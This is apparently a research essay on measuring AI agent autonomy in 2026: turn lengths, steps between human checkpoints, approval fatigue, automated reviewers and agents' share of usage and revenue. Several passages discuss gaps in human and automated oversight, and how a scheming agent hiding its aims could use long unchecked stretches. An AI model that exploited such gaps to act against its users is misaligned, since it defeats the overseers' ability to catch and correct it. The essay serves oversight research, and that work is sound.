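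A fair test of the overhang would compare the size of the tasks people delegate with the size of the tasks agents complete reliably, for the same kind of work. The short median turn doesn't provide this comparison, because some requests, such as asking what a function does, are short to begin with. OpenAI's October figures suggest that the overhang is smaller than METR's horizons imply. If agents finish only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, an engineer who keeps checking on such a task is being sensible rather than underusing the agent. Some overhang probably exists, particularly among newer users, but nobody has measured its size.

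### What distorts turn duration

Faster models shorten turns, but by less than the gain in generation speed, because agents spend much of their time waiting for tools. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, generates text 2.5 times as quickly. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 recorded sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. Within turns, about 60 percent of the time went to running tools, such as software tests, and about 40 percent to generating text. With that split, a 50-minute turn contains 20 minutes of generation. Fast mode would cut generation to 8 minutes and the whole turn to 38, about a quarter less time for the same work.

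Slow tools have the opposite effect. In the same recordings, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of all calls but 85 percent of the time spent on tools. jellyfishresearch examined a few very long turns and found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output, so its long running time did not reflect long-horizon work.

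Session length is an even less reliable measure of how long an agent works than turn length. The average session that Zhu and colleagues recorded stayed open for 8.2 hours, but the agent worked for only about 40 minutes of that time and spent most of the rest waiting for the user to type.

Helpers that work in parallel shorten turns even when the system does more work in total. In the billing example, the single agent needed 30 hours, while the lead agent and its forty helpers finished in 9 hours but used 39 hours of cumulative run time. A company that switched from the single agent to the larger system would cut its longest runs by 70 percent and increase its cumulative run time by 30 percent. Someone who looked only at turn duration might conclude that the company had become more cautious with its agents, when it had given the same job to a larger system.

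The figures can also move because the mix of users changes, even if no individual behaves differently. Suppose 0.4 percent of veteran users' turns last longer than 45 minutes and none of newcomers' turns do. When veterans account for half of all turns, 0.2 percent of turns exceed 45 minutes. This is more than 0.1 percent, so the 99.9th percentile is above 45 minutes. If many newcomers then join and veterans' share of turns falls to a fifth, only 0.08 percent of turns exceed 45 minutes, and the 99.9th percentile drops below 45 minutes.

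This may be part of what happened in early 2026. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic named the larger, more varied user base as one likely reason its longest turns got shorter. In the example, if everyone who joined were a newcomer and took turns as often as existing users, a doubling would cut veterans' share from a half to a quarter, and exactly one turn in a thousand would exceed 45 minutes. Anthropic also suggested that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

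Separate evidence suggests that users differ enough for this to matter. In Anthropic's June study of about 400,000 sessions, the agent took about five actions per request from users whom a classifier rated as novices at the task, and about twelve per request from those rated as experts. The rating reflects knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code, so these experts are not quite the veterans of the example. Breaking the figures down by the month users joined would show whether established users had really changed.

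The choice of percentile also matters. A median counts every turn equally, and most turns are brief. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the median turn lasted 38 seconds but the mean was 4.3 minutes, so the shorter half of turns accounted for at most about 7 percent of agents' working time. The longest 1 percent, each lasting at least 44 minutes, accounted for at least 10 percent. Weighting turns by length therefore better shows how agents spend their time. The 99.9th percentile reflects long turns, but it depends on so few of them that a small group of heavy users, or a slow testing system at one large company, could change it.

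### Later readings

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers nearly 18,000 sessions from January to September 2026, collected from programmers who publish their code openly and had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The median stayed fairly stable over the period, while the length of the longest turns fluctuated.

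The sample is independent of the AI companies, but it is not typical. It comes from early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16 percent of the sessions are from the toolmaker's own code. The dataset also includes logs only when a programmer saves some of the resulting code, so it omits sessions that people abandoned entirely.

The table sets these results beside the other turn measurements.

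| Source | Users and product | Period | Median turn | Long turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive Claude Code users | September 2025 to February 2026 | 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile: under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex | September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 99th percentile: 44 minutes |
| jellyfishresearch | Companies using Claude Code | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 99th percentile: 27 minutes; 99.9th: 94 minutes |
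| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source programmers using Claude Code | January to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 99.9th percentile: 55 minutes |

In all four sources, most turns last a minute or less, and a small number last most of an hour or longer. The users and definitions vary between rows, so differences between the rows are not evidence of a trend. Jellyfish, for example, counts whole minutes and adds one, so even the shortest turn counts as a minute.

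Jellyfish's data also complicate Anthropic's argument about smooth growth. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. A new model can evidently cause a jump, but the mix of users may also help explain this one, since the first people to try a new model probably have the most ambitious projects.

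The recordings from Baumann and colleagues are the best evidence on whether turns kept getting longer during 2026, and they do not show a steady increase. Benchmark horizons would have grown more than fourfold over those eight months at the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November. Requests for day-long tasks also became much more common among Codex users. These findings can all be true if agents got faster, used more helpers, or did large jobs over several turns. Johnston and colleagues found some support for the last possibility. The first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, which suggests people hand over the main job first and follow it with smaller corrections.

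Stable turn lengths are therefore weak evidence against a shift toward long-horizon agents. Evidence that task sizes had also stopped growing would be much stronger. A company could settle this for its own product by publishing task size and turn length for the same jobs. Readers could then see whether a 40-minute turn in September accomplished more than one in January.

### Run times outside programming

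Most of these figures come from programming, where tests let an agent check its own work and continue without help. Anthropic warned that its results may not carry over to other fields. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls on its API, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

The median of 2.5 hours at OpenAI is partly an exception, because it covers staff in every department, including legal and recruiting. Even there, more than a quarter of what people in business roles did with Codex was engineering or coding. Anthropic reported in June that writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 percent of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. If turns in those tasks are shorter or longer than in coding, this shift will change the overall figures.

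Some of the most autonomous work Anthropic found on its API was routine monitoring, such as automated checks on whether a computer system is healthy. Such an agent could run for months with nobody involved and still do no long-horizon work. In contrast, agents that take on larger tasks may finish sooner. Johnston and colleagues describe a study by the AI search company Perplexity that compared its ordinary search product with a more autonomous one on matched general office tasks. The more autonomous product did substantially more of the work and reduced completion time.

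## How much do agents do between human checks?

Long turns mean less oversight only if nobody checks the agent's work along the way. In the billing migration, an engineer might approve each command before the agent runs it, or interrupt the agent after seeing it start on the wrong program. The agent might stop to ask whether it may drop an unused column. The engineer might also review the finished tables before customers' bills depend on them. All four are checkpoints, because a person makes a decision before the work goes on.

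The number of approvals is a poor measure of how closely someone supervises an agent, because approving one plan can replace approving hundreds of commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of research and commercial products, lists systems that ask users to approve single actions, whole plans or finished file changes. The programming agent Devin, for example, asks its user to approve a plan and later the resulting code.

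People also oversee agents in ways that create no checkpoint. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that practitioners also set limits in advance and follow the work as it happens. Denying an agent access to the live customer database, for example, protects customers even when nobody is watching. If an engineer watches closely and sees nothing wrong, the usage logs look the same as if nobody had been watching.

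### Steps per checkpoint

Steps per checkpoint is the average number of actions an agent takes between human checks. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, and a person checks its work five times along the way and reviews the result at the end. This splits the work into six stretches averaging about 33 calls each. If all five checks fall within the first 50 calls, the average is the same, but the last 150 calls go unchecked until the final review.

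| | Checks evenly spaced | Checks at calls 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average stretch | 33 calls | 33 calls |
| Longest stretch | 34 calls | 150 calls |
| Average distance from a mistake to the next check | 17 calls | 58 calls |

The last row assumes that a mistake is equally likely at any call. Most calls in the second case are in the long final stretch, so most mistakes would be too.

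The longest unchecked stretch matters more than the average because in long-horizon work, later steps build on earlier mistakes. If the agent mistakenly decides at call 60 to store money in whole cents, evenly spaced checks give the engineer a chance to notice within seven calls. In the second case, the agent builds on that decision for another 140 calls without a check. An agent would also need a long enough unchecked stretch to deliberately do something its user would refuse, and the average doesn't show whether one exists.

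Users seem to concentrate some of their checks near the start. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected from open-source programmers, the step in which an agent presents its finished plan made up only 0.1 percent of tool calls but was the last call in 14.7 percent of the turns that users interrupted. People may also want more checks partway through. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, the 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end.

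Most published figures are averages. Baumann and colleagues' recordings contain about 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user prompts, or roughly nine calls per prompt. In Anthropic's (2025) study of how its own engineers and researchers used Claude Code, consecutive actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 in six months, according to the summary page *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. These counts treat all actions alike, although a hundred file reads may matter less than one deletion.

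### What usage logs show

Anthropic's February 2026 study of its API and Claude Code has the most detailed figures on oversight. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn the requests off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

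Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude Code improved over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each of nearly a million tool calls made through its API. Claude found some human involvement in 73 percent of calls overall, with 87 percent on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats these figures as upper bounds, which implies that at least 27 percent of calls had no person involved at that point. A customer's staff may still have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

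The difference between simple and complex tasks matters for the debate about scheming, which mostly concerns long, complex work. To explain the difference, Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence anyway.

Agents also create checkpoints by asking questions. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Only 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. When people interrupted, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent).

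Baumann and colleagues found the opposite order in their Claude Code sessions, where users interrupted in 4.5 percent of turns and the agent asked a question in about 3 percent. Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. The two studies' results may both be right, since their users differ, but the second makes it harder to argue that agents reliably limit themselves. Questions are also the only one of the four checkpoints that the agent controls. They help when the agent is honestly uncertain, but an agent hiding its aims would have no reason to ask about them.

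### Is oversight shrinking or changing form?

Anthropic argues that experienced users stop approving each of an agent's actions and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rise together. A less reassuring reading is that users are giving up oversight, and that the extra interruptions replace only a small part of it.

The interruption figures don't establish how much agents do between human checks, because experienced users' turns may contain more work. If new and experienced users differed as much as the task novices and experts in Anthropic's June study, with about five and twelve actions per request, new users would interrupt about once every 100 actions and experienced users about once every 133. Experienced users would then interrupt a larger share of turns but let the agent take more actions between interruptions.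 The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that more interruptions per turn need not mean closer supervision.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. They also asked how often developers approved seven kinds of action without close review, and which safeguards they used. If oversight were only changing form, developers who gave agents more autonomy should have compensated with closer review or more safeguards.

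Developers did not appear to review agents' actions more closely when they gave agents more autonomy. In 48 of the 77 combinations of work and action, more autonomy was significantly linked to more frequent approval without close review, and in none was it linked to closer review. Greater autonomy was also not associated with more safeguards. Overall, 64 percent of respondents often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, and only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did.

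But 57 percent said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, as Anthropic's reading predicts. About half reported carefully reviewing most or all of the code that agents wrote. Even in that group, 61 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidently, some developers who review the code carefully still approve actions the agent takes along the way without checking them closely. This matters because some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, may leave no trace in the finished code.

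These answers are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample. They found that differences between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2 percent. A change in the mix of users could therefore distort oversight figures as well as turn lengths.

The approvals may have provided little protection in the first place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about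 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. The result was less extreme in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. They approved between 40 and 67 percent of the overreaching actions that the system asked them about, depending on the approval system. The chance that a person catches a bad action clearly depends on how the request looks and what else the person is doing. Still, an approval in either experiment was a much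 weaker check than one would assume from counting checkpoints.

Frequent approvals can keep the steps-per-checkpoint figure low while giving little protection. If the billing agent asked permission for each of its 2,400 steps, the longest unchecked stretch would be one step, but by the fiftieth request the engineer might be approving almost everything.

People are much more critical of plans and results than of individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A small AI model identified the pushback, and its labels matched human labels 79 percent of the time. The pushback rate was stable over the study's eight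 months, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent.

This kind of review works best for faults people can see. Pushback was most common, at 74 percent, in two groups of requests, one of which concerned the visible parts of websites and apps. Security faults are harder to notice. Users pushed back about as often when agents wrote nearly all the code, but that code introduced about 3.8 times as many detected vulnerabilities per line as code from sessions in which people wrote it all.

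Jellyfishresearch found low human involvement in 83 percent of the longest Claude Code turns and in 9 percent of short ones. This apparent loss of oversight is much larger, but part of it may come from the measure of involvement, which is the percentage of a turn's time during which a person is active. One minute of attention is half of a two-minute turn and about 1 percent of a 94-minute one, so involvement by this measure would fall in long turns even if people did as much checking.

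The evidence suggests that many programmers have largely stopped checking individual actions, though those checks may not have caught much. They still check plans and results, but there is little sign that they check them more carefully to compensate. In long-horizon work, agents therefore probably run for longer without a check between the plan and the result.

### Agents outside programming

The best evidence from other fields is older. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in regular use or pilot projects, across 26 fields including finance, healthcare and corporate services. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68 percent said their agent could take at most ten steps before it needed user input, and 47 percent said at most four.

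At ten steps per checkpoint, the 2,400-step billing migration would require about 240 checks, so systems with these limits are not doing work of that kind on their own. The survey question had only 60 answers, so sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points either way. It also asked how many steps an agent *can* take, a limit set by its builders, whereas the figure of roughly nine calls per prompt in the programming sessions measures what agents did. The survey counted other software as users, and about 7 percent of the deployed systems mainly served other programs, so a few of the reported stops may not have involved a person.

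Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, whose answers suggest that the low limits were deliberate. In 16 cases, the builders had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helped clinicians obtain insurance approval by looking up coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. Another investigated computer system failures, but engineers carried out its recommendations. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment. Experimental systems in the wider survey had higher step limits than deployed ones, so builders apparently tightened control when real users became involved.

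The survey ended in October 2025, before a year of rapid progress in AI. The 2026 studies by Wu, Salerno and Baumann and their colleagues all concern software work, so they can't show whether limits elsewhere have loosened. Anthropic's API data partly update the picture to early 2026, because about half of the tool calls came from outside software engineering. Claude rated the autonomy of different uses from 1 to 10, giving 3.2 to retrieving patients' medical records and 7.6 to sending meeting reminders. These ratings are useful mainly for comparing tasks.

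Anthropic also gave a reason to expect slower change in other fields, where checking a result, such as a legal or medical judgment, may take as much expertise as producing it. A company that can't easily review the finished result has more reason to keep human checks along the way.

### Does an automated reviewer count as a checkpoint?

Some products now have a second AI system, instead of a person, review an agent's proposed actions. This reviewer allows actions it considers safe and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. If it blocks too many, the product goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made such a reviewer the default for many users of Claude Code, its programming tool, in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other apps.

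The case for counting the reviewer as a checkpoint is that it seems to do the job better than people do. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. People refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 89.6 percent, less than one percentage point more than the reviewer alone. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as the announcement, agreed that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he noted that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

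The case against counting it is that the reviewer has a narrower task. It would probably stop the billing agent from deleting the customer database, but it would have no reason to object to storing money in whole cents, which is harmless in itself and wrong only for this company's taxes. An engineer asked to approve the same command might notice the problem, though a tired one probably wouldn't. A reviewer built on a similar model may also share the agent's blind spots, which is the problem Drexler raised about using copies to check one another.

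To measure a shift toward unified long-horizon agents, a checkpoint should require a person. Otherwise an agent could work for a week with no human input and still appear closely supervised. Automated review should be counted separately, as a safeguard that limits what an unsupervised agent can do. If an automated reviewer examines all 200 calls in the earlier example and no person looks until the end, the longest stretch without any check is one call, and the longest without a human check is 200.

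The new default also makes it harder to compare auto-approval rates over time. In February, a rising share of auto-approved sessions was some evidence of growing trust, because users had to choose that setting. Since August, many new users have had an automated reviewer by default. A jump in auto-approval between the two dates could therefore come entirely from Anthropic's decision, even if users were no more willing to leave an agent alone.

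## What share of AI use and revenue comes from agents?

The figures on working time and oversight cover tasks that people have already given to agents, so they don't show how common such tasks are compared with other uses of AI. For OpenAI's products in June 2026, agents' share of use ranged from under 1 percent to over 99 percent, depending on whose use was counted and whether it was measured in people or tokens. Agents' share of revenue is harder to establish, because the clearest breakdown of sales, from Anthropic, is by how customers pay rather than by type of product.

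### Few users, many tokens

Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT using data from the 28 days to June 11, 2026, treating Codex as OpenAI's agentic product and ChatGPT as its conversational one. The table's first column gives the share of people active on either product who used Codex at all. The second gives Codex's share of output tokens (the text the models wrote).

| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
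|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations outside OpenAI | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ because people who use Codex generate far more text with it than most people generate with ChatGPT. Fewer than 1 percent of individuals use Codex, and the figures imply that they each produce, on average, at least about 20 times as many tokens there as the average individual produces in ChatGPT. For outside organisations, the multiple is about ten.

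A similar gap appears within a single profession. At outside organisations, the average engineer produced 26.8 percent of their tokens with Codex, yet Codex produced 88.3 percent of all the engineers' tokens combined. Johnston and colleagues calculated the first figure by averaging the engineers' individual percentages, so an engineer who asked one question counted as much as one who ran agents all day. They calculated the second from the engineers' pooled tokens, which gives the heaviest users the most weight.

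Suppose 27 of 100 engineers use only Codex, the other 73 use only ChatGPT, and each Codex user generates 20 times as many tokens as each ChatGPT user. Codex's share of each engineer's tokens then averages 27 percent, but its share of all their tokens pooled together is 88 percent (540/613). Real engineers mix the two products, but the example reproduces both published numbers almost exactly. The average better measures how far agents have spread among engineers, while the pooled share better measures where the computing power goes. Legal staff show the same pattern at a lower level, with an average of 1.9 percent and a pooled share of 17.6 percent.

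All of these shares were rising quickly. The share of active users at outside organisations who used Codex was barely above zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Inside OpenAI, the legal and recruiting departments produced almost none of their tokens with Codex in January 2026. That share rose to about 20 percent by early April and about 75 percent within another month, while OpenAI was running training sessions to encourage staff to use Codex.

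Part of that change may come from people asking Codex the same short questions they used to ask ChatGPT, which raises Codex's share even though they aren't delegating anything new. This presumably accounts for some of Codex's 99.8 percent share among OpenAI's staff.

These shares also exclude anything that runs through OpenAI's API, so the billing pipeline would not appear in either column. Johnston and colleagues compare agents with chat, but the debate about scheming depends on how agents compare with bounded components. If companies moved their chats to Codex and built ten times as many pipelines in the same year, Codex's share would rise even though AI use as a whole might have become more modular.

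### Tokens, requests and repeated prompts

Agents' share of AI use depends on whether we count tokens, requests or calls to the model. If one agent task uses as many tokens as 100 chats, and a company's staff send 100 chats for every task they give an agent, agents account for half of the tokens but only one request in 101, or about 1 percent. An agent calls the model again after each action, so if the task takes 50 calls and each chat takes one, agents account for a third of the calls.

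Agents' share of tokens can also change without any change in how people use AI. Suppose agents account for 50 percent of a company's tokens, and a new model lets them finish the same tasks with half as many. If other use stays the same, their share falls to 33 percent, although staff delegate as much as before.

Agents use so many tokens largely because they keep rereading their own history. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software around it usually resends the record of the work so far each time. For example, an agent that starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 at each step has a 21,000-token prompt by its twentieth call. By then it has sent 230,000 tokens in total, about nine-tenths of them repeats, up from 65,000 after ten calls. Doubling the number of steps multiplied the total input by about 3.5, so token counts exaggerate the growth of long tasks compared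 with short ones.

Providers reduce the cost of this repetition through caching, which means keeping a processed copy of the repeated text and charging less to reuse it. Many usage totals still count cached tokens. Johnston and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only output tokens, so their shares are not directly comparable with shares of all tokens.

### OpenRouter's data

OpenRouter passes requests from users and their software to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from the year to November 2025. The data included each request's size, timing and model, but not its text.

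They reported several changes as signs of a rise in agents. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000, and the average response from about 150 to 400. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, went from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half. Requests that ended with the model calling a tool also grew as a share of tokens, apart from a spike in May that came largely from one big account. Programming rose from about 11 percent of tokens to over 50 percent.

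The spread of agents would produce all of these changes, but so would other uses of AI. A person can paste a long contract into a chat, ask a reasoning model a single question, or trigger one tool call by asking for today's weather. A fixed pipeline can repeatedly send long prompts to reasoning models.

Averages and token shares can't establish that the median request was already part of an agent-like loop, though Aubakirova and colleagues concluded that it was. They found that programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens, while prompts for other work had stayed fairly short. If a quarter of requests were programming requests of 20,000 tokens and the rest still had 1,500, the average would be 6,125 tokens, very close to the reported figure, but the median would still be 1,500.

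Agents overtook people in OpenRouter's token counts in 2026, according to a SaaStr article about a conversation with OpenRouter's chief operating officer. By August, agents were using roughly five times as many tokens as people, according to *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026). Mboizi attributes the analysis to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose staff co-wrote the 2025 study. PPC Land reported that agents' use had grown about fourteenfold since February. These are press accounts of OpenRouter's data, so the exact ratio is less certain than the direction.

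Together, the two figures allow a rough check on the earlier conclusion that agents were already the norm in December 2025. If people's use stayed level between February and August, agents' share of tokens rose from about 26 percent to 83 percent. For agents to have had half of the tokens in February, people's use would have had to nearly triple over the same period. That is possible, since the whole platform was growing, but if it didn't happen, the conclusion was premature.

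Mboizi also notes that much of the agents' consumption was cached input. If nine-tenths of agents' tokens were repeats, as in the 20-call example, and none of people's were, agents would have accounted for half as much new text as people. That case is extreme because chats also resend earlier messages, but a large part of agents' fivefold lead in tokens may still come from repeated input.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. ontargetish's *AI agents now burn more tokens than humans, blowing enterprise budgets*, an unsigned and therefore weak source, puts its traffic at 28 trillion tokens a week, about 1 percent of AI use worldwide. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates about 250 trillion a month by the summer, roughly twice that rate. OpenRouter doesn't carry traffic from ChatGPT's or Claude's own apps, which serve a large share of the world's chat users.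 Its customers are disproportionately developers who want to switch between models. The finding is good evidence that agents grew very fast among those developers, but it doesn't reliably show agents' share of all AI use.

### Counting the people who use agents

Counting users avoids the inflation in token counts, but it gives someone who tries an agent once the same weight as someone who runs several all day. Weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, with faster growth among people who were not developers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company and its competitors. One percent of a billion is ten million, which is a rough upper limit on the number of individual Codex users in June.

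Anthropic has compared the growth of its two main agent products, Claude Code and Cowork. It released Cowork, its agent for office work, as a research preview in January 2026. Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point", according to the securities filing quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). This comparison doesn't include user numbers. It also favors Cowork, because Claude Code came out in February 2025, when Anthropic had far fewer customers to offer a new product to.

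Such counts will soon be less useful. In September 2026, Anthropic began to merge Cowork with its ordinary chat app, starting with subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. These users can now ask a question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation. OpenAI is also bringing Codex, ChatGPT and a newer product called ChatGPT Work closer together. If Anthropic counted everyone with access to the merged app as an agent user, the number would jump even if nobody delegated more work. If it counted only people who had started a multi-step task, the result would depend on how it defined such a task. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users and messages to become less informative for similar reasons, and suggest tracking the work that people delegate.

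### Revenue

Revenue could be a better measure than users or tokens, because people usually pay more for something they value more. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison argues that agents for programming and general work finally gave both companies a product that customers will pay a lot for. In February 2026, ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers. Willison bases his argument mainly on how the companies changed their prices, and he doesn't have figures for what agents earned.

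Anthropic published detailed accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 80 percent of it from customers who pay by usage. A November amendment added the third quarter. Using the amendment, Sacra reports $33.2 billion for the first nine months, with $26.3 billion (79 percent) from usage and $6.9 billion (21 percent) from subscriptions.

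Agents' share of revenue could be higher or lower than the 79 percent that comes from usage fees. Usage fees cover agents that work overnight, but they also cover programs that sort incoming emails with one model call each. Some agent revenue also comes from subscriptions, which include the coding agent Claude Code.

Some usage revenue probably has little to do with either agents or ordinary customers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 percent of its nine-month revenue came from customers who broke its rules. That is between $1.7 and $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, in which someone sends a model enormous numbers of queries and uses the answers to train another model.

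Claude Code's revenue is the closest figure to agent revenue. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* puts it at over $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, about 18 percent of Anthropic's $14 billion total. Revenue from agents that other companies build on Anthropic's API would add to that share.

The same article refers to unnamed reports that Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue reached 50 to 60 percent in the spring. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic announced annualised revenue of $47 billion in May. Half or more of that would be at least $23 billion, so Claude Code would have grown more than ninefold in about three months while Anthropic as a whole grew a little over threefold. This isn't impossible given Anthropic's unusual growth in 2026, but the unnamed reports are not enough reason to believe it.

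These numbers are not all of the same kind, as the table shows.

| Figure | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Revenue for a full year, from its filing |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Revenue for part of a year, from its amended filing |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $47 billion | Run rate announced by the company |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | $80 billion | Run rate estimated by Sacra |
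| Claude Code, February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | Run rate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Audited revenue, known through a leak |

Auditors must check the full-year accounts in such a filing, but US rules allow part-year figures to be unaudited. A run rate is weaker evidence than either, because it projects recent sales over a whole year. Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who cites an unnamed source on how Anthropic calculates its run rate. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two.

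When a company is growing this fast, its run rate can be far above what it has earned. Sacra puts Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 at $9 billion, about twice its revenue for that year. Run rate also magnifies one-off jobs. If a customer spends $1 million on agents for a single database migration during the 28 days used in the calculation, the run rate rises by $13 million, even if the customer never orders another.

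Leaked financial figures can be accurate. In September, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.5 billion in a single quarter. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) noted that these numbers came from a leak, and the public filing later matched them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI's revenue total is therefore reliable, but it doesn't separate Codex from ChatGPT, and it covers a year in which very few ChatGPT users had tried Codex.

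Even someone with full access to a company's accounts would have to choose how to divide subscription revenue between chat and agents. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for a plan that covers both chat and Claude Code, and makes 100 chat requests and one agent request that uses as many tokens as all the chats combined. Dividing the fee by tokens attributes $50 to agents, while dividing it by requests attributes about $1. The customer may have subscribed entirely for the agent, which neither method would show.

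Adding up the sales of companies that make agents wouldn't reliably measure agents' share either. When a company buys access to Claude and sells its own programming agent on top, both it and Anthropic record revenue from the same work. If it switches to a model with openly available weights, Anthropic's revenue falls but the amount of agent work doesn't. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sales through cloud companies can add to the double counting. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run.

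Agents' share of revenue could fall in a quarter when people gave them considerably more to do, because the cost per task can fall too. Anthropic stated in its filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. A customer who switches has to delegate about two-thirds more tasks before Anthropic earns as much as before.

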